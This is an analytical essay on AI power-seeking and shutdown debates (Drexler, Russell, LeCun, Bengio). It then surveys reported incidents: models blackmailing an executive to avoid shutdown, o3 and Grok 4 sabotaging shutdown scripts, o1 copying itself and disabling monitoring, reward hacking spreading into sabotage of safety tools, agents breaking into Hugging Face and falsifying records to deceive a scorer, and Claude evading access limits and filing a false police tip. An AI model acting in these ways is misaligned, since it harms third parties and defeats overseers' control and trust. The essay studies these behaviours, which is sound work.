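K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubted that superintelligence had to take the form of an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might propose drug molecules, another predict which are toxic and a third plan the laboratory tests, while people decide what to make. Other services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep improving. If a system has to deliver a list of molecules by noon, and its training has given it no goals beyond that, continuing to run after noon does not further its goals.

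The main objection is economic. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system that acts for itself will beat one that waits for a person to approve each step, and will learn faster if it can choose its own experiments and calculations. Companies have so far moved in the direction Branwen predicted. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes how they train the most advanced models and lists "agentic training", in which a model learns to complete tasks by using software and dealing with people. Drexler may still be right that people could have the benefits without the agents, but that would mean giving up products that customers want to buy.

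### A machine that doesn't know what people want

Russell's own proposal, in *Human Compatible* (2019), is still an agent, but one whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out unsure what those preferences are and treats human behaviour as evidence of them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, worked out what this uncertainty implies for shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016).

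Suppose a robot has a plan that is worth +10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot lets the owner decide, and the owner judges correctly, the plan goes ahead only when it is good, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, because the owner's decision carries information that the robot lacks.

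The robot's reason to defer weakens as the robot becomes more confident or the owner less reliable. If the robot is certain that the plan is worth +10, and the owner wrongly stops good plans 10% of the time, it gets 10 by acting and an average of 9 by deferring, so it prefers to act. Even a less certain robot does better by acting if it is more than about 95% sure that the plan is good, assuming this owner always stops bad plans.

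If the robot's confidence is justified, the owner loses nothing on average by being overruled. The danger is a robot that is confidently wrong. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that mistakes in the robot's model of human preferences can remove its reason to accept shutdown, and an off switch is supposed to protect against those same mistakes. Russell's remedy is to start the machine with beliefs broad enough that it never rules out the truth. That is sensible, but it's hard to say how to do it in a large neural network, because nobody writes down the network's beliefs.

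### LeCun's guardrails and the Munk Debate

LeCun would give the machine definite objectives and control which plans it can choose. In what he calls objective-driven AI, a world model predicts the outcome of each possible sequence of actions, a cost function scores that outcome, and the system searches for the sequence with the lowest cost. *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on a 2023 talk by LeCun, explains that this search happens while the system is running, not only during training. Guardrails are further costs or constraints that every plan must satisfy, whatever the task.

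A strict constraint is better than the penalty that the coffee robot needed, because a rule that excludes every plan for disabling the human works however high the stakes are. But the constraint covers only what the designers thought to exclude, which might not include Zador's forcefield. It also works only if the world model correctly predicts the consequences of each plan.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, predicts in *Munk AI debate* (2023) that the design would produce human-level AIs "pursuing their own interests with callous disregard for humanity". In a more technical critique from the same year, he objects that LeCun wants built-in costs that make the machine care about people but hasn't explained how to compute them. It's easy to write code that detects a low battery, but nobody knows how to write code that detects whether a person is flourishing. Hinton's proposal to build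 AI that cares for people as a mother cares for her baby has the same problem.

LeCun has been fairly open that the idea was unfinished. "So we don't know if it works," he said in June 2023, in an interview that The Hub, a Canadian publication, recorded before the Munk Debate in Toronto. At the debate, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

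LeCun repeated his 2019 argument about orangutans and power-seeking, and said that people would build machines "to be subservient to us". He compared making them safe to making turbojets safe, which took long and difficult engineering. If safety proved impossible, he said, people wouldn't build the machines.

Mitchell gave a different reason, telling The Hub that current systems have no desires and "don't want anything", and that people project goals onto machines that talk. Von Wendt (2023) reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that she also argued in the debate that a superintelligence would be smart enough to understand what people really want. Byrnes replies that common sense has two parts, knowledge and motivation, and that a system can have the first without the second. Some human sociopaths, for example, know that it's wrong to murder a friend and take his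 belongings but aren't moved by that knowledge. The takeover argument also doesn't require desires in Mitchell's sense, since a chess program can beat a person without having them.

Bengio gave The Hub the usual instrumental argument, and added that an AI trying to control its surroundings might need to please or fool people. Tegmark likewise expected an AI with a misaligned goal to harm people as a by-product, as humans have wiped out species by clearing forests for money. He also described how people could lose control even if machines never sought power. Companies with AI chief executives and armies with AI generals might outcompete those without, and people would hand over control one decision at a time. None of the designs discussed here would prevent this handover.

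Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports that 67% of the audience supported the motion beforehand and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers took the second vote by email, and support was 64%. The debate is recorded as a win for LeCun and Mitchell, but the three-point swing could easily be noise because it's unclear how many people replied.

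Byrnes noticed that LeCun and his opponents partly agreed. LeCun said there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit the risk so that they would solve it. Even if people did solve it, that wouldn't show that AI would be safe without their efforts. LeCun's position is compatible with the claim that AI would seek power by default, but he disputes that anyone competent would leave that default in place.

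### Bengio's change of mind and the Scientist AI

In 2019 Bengio had mostly mediated the debate, and he thought it reasonable to hope that people could handle misalignment. ChatGPT changed his mind. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he recalled that progress had been much faster than he and his colleagues expected. He told The Hub in 2023 that he should have paid more attention to the link between intelligence and power, and that he had been thinking it through for only a few months.

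He now holds that the usual training methods create the problem. Models first learn to imitate text by people pursuing their own goals, and then learn by trial and error to get results or please human raters. In his September 2026 essay, he argues that self-preservation can emerge from both stages, because survival helps with most goals and is a constant theme in human writing. The World Economic Forum (2026) quotes him comparing AI development to raising a tiger cub, which may or may not grow into a dangerous adult.

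Bengio's alternative, the Scientist AI, is a system that makes predictions but has no goals. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares it to the laws of physics, which yield predictions but don't favour any outcome. The system should approximate the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities obtained by updating on all the evidence.

Human writing is full of lies and wishful thinking, so a preliminary step labels verified facts differently from people's claims. If a company's brochure calls its product safe, the training data records that the company made this claim. A user can then ask how likely the product is to be safe and get the predictor's own estimate instead of an imitation of the brochure. Bengio would also use the predictor to supervise agents. Before an agent acts, the predictor would estimate the chance of serious harm, and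 a simple rule would block the action if that chance were too high.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published in June 2026, makes the formal case. For the rule to allow a harmful action, a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm across many different questions in a coordinated way. Such patterns are rare among the networks that training starts from, and nothing in the training directly rewards them. Given assumptions about how training proceeds and how rare dangerous predictors are, training will probably not produce one. The conclusion depends mostly on those assumptions, and the assumption that dangerous predictors are rare is close to what a sceptic would want shown.

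The proof also doesn't cover how people use a safe predictor. Somebody could repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to make a company richer, and take each action it gives. The predictor would still have no goals, but the combined system would be an agent, with an agent's reasons to gain power. The paper acknowledges that its guarantees don't rule this out. Branwen's economic argument suggests that people would do it.

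LeCun rejected the whole approach in February 2026, after Bengio spoke at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. In a post reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he wrote that Bengio had said AI systems should make predictions without any goal, because goals could give them dangerous drives. LeCun answered that no system can do anything useful without an objective, and that AI systems should be unable to do anything except fulfil the goals people give them, within guardrails.

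LeCun is right that even a predictor has an objective in training, which is accuracy. But that objective need not give the finished system a preference about how the world turns out. A weather forecasting program, for example, is useful even though it has no stake in whether it rains. LeCun's claim is more convincing for systems that act, and there the two proposals are closer than the exchange suggests, because both end with an agent whose plans must pass a safety check. LeCun would have designers build the check into the objective, while Bengio would base it on an honest prediction of harm. Bengio's version seems better suited to dangers that nobody listed in advance, provided the predictor is honest.

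LeCun and Bengio also agree that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and agents, are unsafe. LeCun thinks this is because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text, while Bengio blames goals they have acquired by accident. LeCun told The Hub in 2023 that he expected such models to disappear within five years. His confidence about safety therefore rests mostly on the systems he expects to replace them, but companies are deploying the current ones as agents. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) shows that he was still confident in October 2026. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he blamed that year's incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them. Even if poor containment explains how those agents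 got out, it doesn't explain why they were trying to.

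## What training produces and how AI systems have behaved

If an AI's goals come from a particular training process, as Thorstad insisted, they depend on what that process favours. Training is a kind of selection, though not natural selection, in which developers keep whatever scores best.

### Patterns that score well

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) that training can strengthen policies that seek influence for their own purposes. Training searches through an enormous number of policies, or ways of choosing what to do, and strengthens those that score well. Christiano argued that once some policies understand the world well enough, one that seeks influence will score well too, because doing the job is the best way to gain influence. Scores therefore can't be used to distinguish it from a policy that simply aims to do the job.

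Christiano thought that suppressing such policies might backfire, since penalising every visible sign of influence-seeking favours policies that hide it. He didn't know how often training would produce them. He worried that many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might be doing roughly what people want before it is sophisticated enough to gain anything by pretending. On balance, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

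In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that "narrow target" reasoning would also show that machine learning doesn't work. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs and is given 1,000 new photographs. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label them, and nearly all get about half the photographs wrong. If the reasoning were sound, the network would do no better than guessing, but real networks do far better. Belrose and Pope concluded that the number of possible bad goals is no evidence about which goals training will produce. They put the chance that AI systems would spontaneously start scheming (feigning good behaviour to gain power later) at perhaps 0.1% or less.

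Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that they should have counted settings of the network's billions of adjustable numbers instead of labellings. The network's behaviour depends on those numbers, and far more settings produce simple rules than complicated ones, so counting settings correctly predicts that the network does well on new photographs. I think this reply successfully defends counting as a method but not the conclusion, which now depends on whether influence-seeking is simple for a network to learn compared with doing the job for its own sake.

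A network can also perform well in new situations and still have learned the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent skilfully avoided the obstacles, ran to the far right and ignored the coin. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward. This supports Christiano's point that when two goals earn the same score, we can't use the score to tell which one a network has learned. The experiment didn't show an agent seeking influence, however.

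### Imitation, and training for results

Language models are a harder case because they begin by learning to predict text. The pseudonymous writer Janus argued in *Simulators* (2022) that such a model is best understood as a simulator of characters. It can continue a saint's diary or a swindler's letter equally well, and any goals belong to the character. On this view, a model that pleads for its life is simulating a character who fears death, which does not mean that the model itself fears it.

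Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds pointed out in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a system merely playing a character with a survival instinct could still do real harm if it had access to email or a bank account. Such a system can draw on many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off.

In the agentic training that Bengio described, developers then reward these models for results, such as code that passes its tests. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 paper from Anthropic, examined what happens when a model can fake those results. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments from Claude's development where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, it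 also began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, though no one had trained it to do these things.

When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Reward alone can't explain the difference, since the rewards were the same. Plausibly, the model had learned from human writing what sort of character cheats against the rules, and took on that character's other traits too. So training for results can combine with imitation, rather than simply replacing it, and cause wider misbehaviour.

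This makes it hard to tell why an AI resists shutdown or breaks a rule. It may be following its task too literally, in which case clearer instructions should stop the behaviour. If it is imitating a character, changing the story should change what it does. If it seeks power only as a means, it should stop seeking power when power doesn't help with the task. A wish for control itself would persist after the task was finished or hopeless.

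### The blackmail test

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that recent Claude models never or almost never blackmail in the best-known test scenario, where earlier ones did so routinely.

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies. Each model managed email at a fictional firm and had an ordinary business goal. It read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Instructing the models not to do such things made blackmail less frequent but didn't eliminate it.

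The researchers also varied the models' reasons for resisting. The models hardly ever misbehaved when they faced no threat of replacement and their goal didn't conflict with the company's, which fits the instrumental argument. But many models still resorted to blackmail when the replacement would share their goal. Such a replacement would presumably carry on the same work, so blackmail did little to advance that goal. Imitation would explain this result better, as would some attachment to staying in operation.

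Critics found the scenario contrived because the experimenters had deliberately closed off milder ways for the model to protect its goal, and had it discover an affair hours before a shutdown. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on AI scheming to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, which relied heavily on striking anecdotes and were too quick to attribute human abilities to animals. In the experiment, Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in only 7% of those where it stated that it was a test, which is evidence against the idea that the models recognised a test and played along. If anything, suspecting a test made it behave better, so tests may understate how often models misbehave.

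Chin describes a May 2026 Anthropic study, *Teaching Claude Why*, in which researchers trained Claude on examples of safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This is some evidence that the blackmail came from imitation rather than a calculation that it would work, since stories would be unlikely to have much effect on such a calculation. However, the stories can't account for the whole drop.

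Chin is less encouraged because Anthropic has since found other bad behaviour in tests of agents, including secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. He infers that the underlying motive to defend a goal will reappear in another form. The tampering may come from such a motive, but helping a user commit fraud looks more like too much obedience.

### The shutdown tests

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran a simpler experiment in 2025. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and went on to answer more problems. OpenAI's o3 resisted in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 even when it had one.

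The drop from 79 to 7 suggests that o3 was mostly trying to finish its assignment. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind pointed out in *Self-Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models had conflicting instructions, to complete the problems and to allow the shutdown, and weren't told which mattered more. When they added that the shutdown instruction took priority over everything else, the resistance in their experiments disappeared, whereas a system determined to survive would presumably have kept resisting.

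Palisade then made its instructions clearer. By Chin's account, resistance fell in the October 2025 tests but persisted in most models. xAI's Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time, so ambiguous instructions can't be the whole explanation, at least for that model. Palisade suggests that training on maths and coding rewards correct answers so heavily that models learn to get around obstacles, including some of their instructions. This would be a drive in Omohundro's original sense, and it doesn't require a fear of being switched off.

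Models also resisted shutdown more often when Palisade told them that they would never run again. Palisade called this survival behaviour. The models might equally have been imitating films in which machines rebel after being told something similar. A purely task-driven system could also respond the same way if it took the sentence to mean that it could not finish the problems later.

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Palisade's paper on the experiments, covers 13 models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for 12 of them might well be evidence against widespread resistance. It also separates the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will resist it when doing so leads to catastrophe. Interfering with a shutdown script to answer another maths problem supports only the first claim.

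Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had earlier studied OpenAI's o1. It gave the model a strongly worded goal and let it discover that its developers planned to replace it. By Chin's figures, o1 tried to copy itself over its replacement or otherwise interfere in about 2% of tests, and tried to disable its monitoring in about 5%. Without the strong wording, attempts to disable monitoring fell below 1%. Apollo wanted to know whether the model could recognise these strategies as useful. It evidently could, but this doesn't mean it is inclined to use them in ordinary work.

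### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, without an experimenter having arranged it. The test, ExploitGym, required each agent to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. About 30–40% of the targets turned out to be impossible to exploit that way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company had not intended to release.

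The fullest account of the agents' reasoning is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation organisation METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

An agent with an impossible task started the main message board by asking for help. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct string for any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks, but they had read the paper describing the test and wrongly inferred that an automated scorer would check how they got the answer, so they set out to deceive the scorer. One agent passed its notes to another with the same task and a larger budget, and the successor handed out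 hundreds of assignments. Other agents divided up the work, vetoed one another's plans and devised digital signatures to prove who had sent a message.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about the scorer. An AI classified the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour, and many gave several. Of the 100, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited solutions or records of other attempts, 66 cited a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 cited helping the other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

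This behaviour broke the agents' instructions, which allowed them to use only the specified weakness. Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds, and one justified itself with "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed restraint, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. But the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

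Seeking power as a means fits this behavior much better. The agents gathered credentials, internet access and control over other people's computers because these might help them pass a test, which is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. But they didn't reason very well about how to reach that goal. The scorer they treated as a threat didn't exist, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents often attacked without a clear idea of how it would help, looking for anything useful. This looks more like a learned habit of acquiring capabilities than the behavior of the optimal agents in Turner's theorems. A habit may be no safer, because it can continue even when acquiring more is pointless.

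The agents' treatment of one another is harder to explain. Some gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the group, often under pressure from agents acting as recruiters. One was told to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and it agreed, already believing that it had spoiled its own chances. An agent that cared only about its own task would have had no reason to share discoveries as freely as most of these did, and one with a strong survival instinct would have been unlikely to volunteer. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that agents had learned to collaborate in some of their training. They may have extended that to strangers, and their talk of honour and fairness suggests that they were also partly imitating people in a team.

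The agents showed little sign of a lasting wish for control. The coordinating agent with the large budget hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its own target, and it seemed to lose interest when others found no connection. Greenblatt notes in his shorter summary of the investigation (2026) that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they worked hard at altering their own records to fool the scorer. At least 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all apparently small tests.

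The investigation could not rule out such a wish. It covered events only up to July 13, and OpenAI has said that agents continued to compromise its own infrastructure after that. The investigators could not question the main model, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. Copies of that model had carried out roughly 5% of the attack, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it read about.

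### Claude's smaller trespasses

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes more ordinary cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September.

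Getting past a paywall to finish a task is a very small-scale example of seeking power as a means to an end. Submitting a false police tip is different. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the name and contact fields blank. It is hard to see what the model could have gained. It seems to have filled in the form with what a witness might write, and a false statement to the police can do harm even without a motive.

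Anthropic has offered a further explanation for some of the more serious cases. According to Fortune (2026), the company found that its Mythos 5 model kept treating its surroundings as a simulation even after encountering evidence that it was on the live internet. Anthropic called this "motivated reasoning", and also found the model willing to take harmful actions to complete its task. An agent's actions are less sinister if it mistakenly believes nothing is real, but they are no safer, particularly if the agent tends to keep that belief because it is convenient.

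### Leaky sandboxes or instrumental convergence?

LeCun told Forlini that the agents in these incidents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the incidents were "totally preventable". In the Hugging Face incident, the first claim is wrong, since the agents knew that the attack was outside their instructions. It would be more accurate to say that they did what their training had rewarded, which was to keep trying until they got a passing score. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) criticizes the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism. That is fair, but an agent can break into another company's computers without having a rebellious character.

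Chin thinks the laboratory results show instrumental convergence, though he agrees with LeCun that no survival instinct is involved. In his view, the incentive comes from the goal and the environment together, so telling the system not to act on it will not reliably work.

The shutdown tests on Grok 4 and the Hugging Face attack both fit this account. The blackmail test fits it less well, because recent Claude models almost never act on the incentive in that scenario, though it hasn't changed since 2025. Chin himself observes that the differences between companies' models suggest particular training choices are responsible. The same incentive can therefore be present for every model while training determines which models act on it, so developers have more influence over how models behave than the word "convergence" suggests. It is less clear whether training against a known test will also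 work in situations that nobody has thought to test.

LeCun's remedy, better sandboxes, would have helped in July. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Containment also has a practical limit, because customers want agents to send email, spend money and use other people's websites, which a fully isolated agent can't do.
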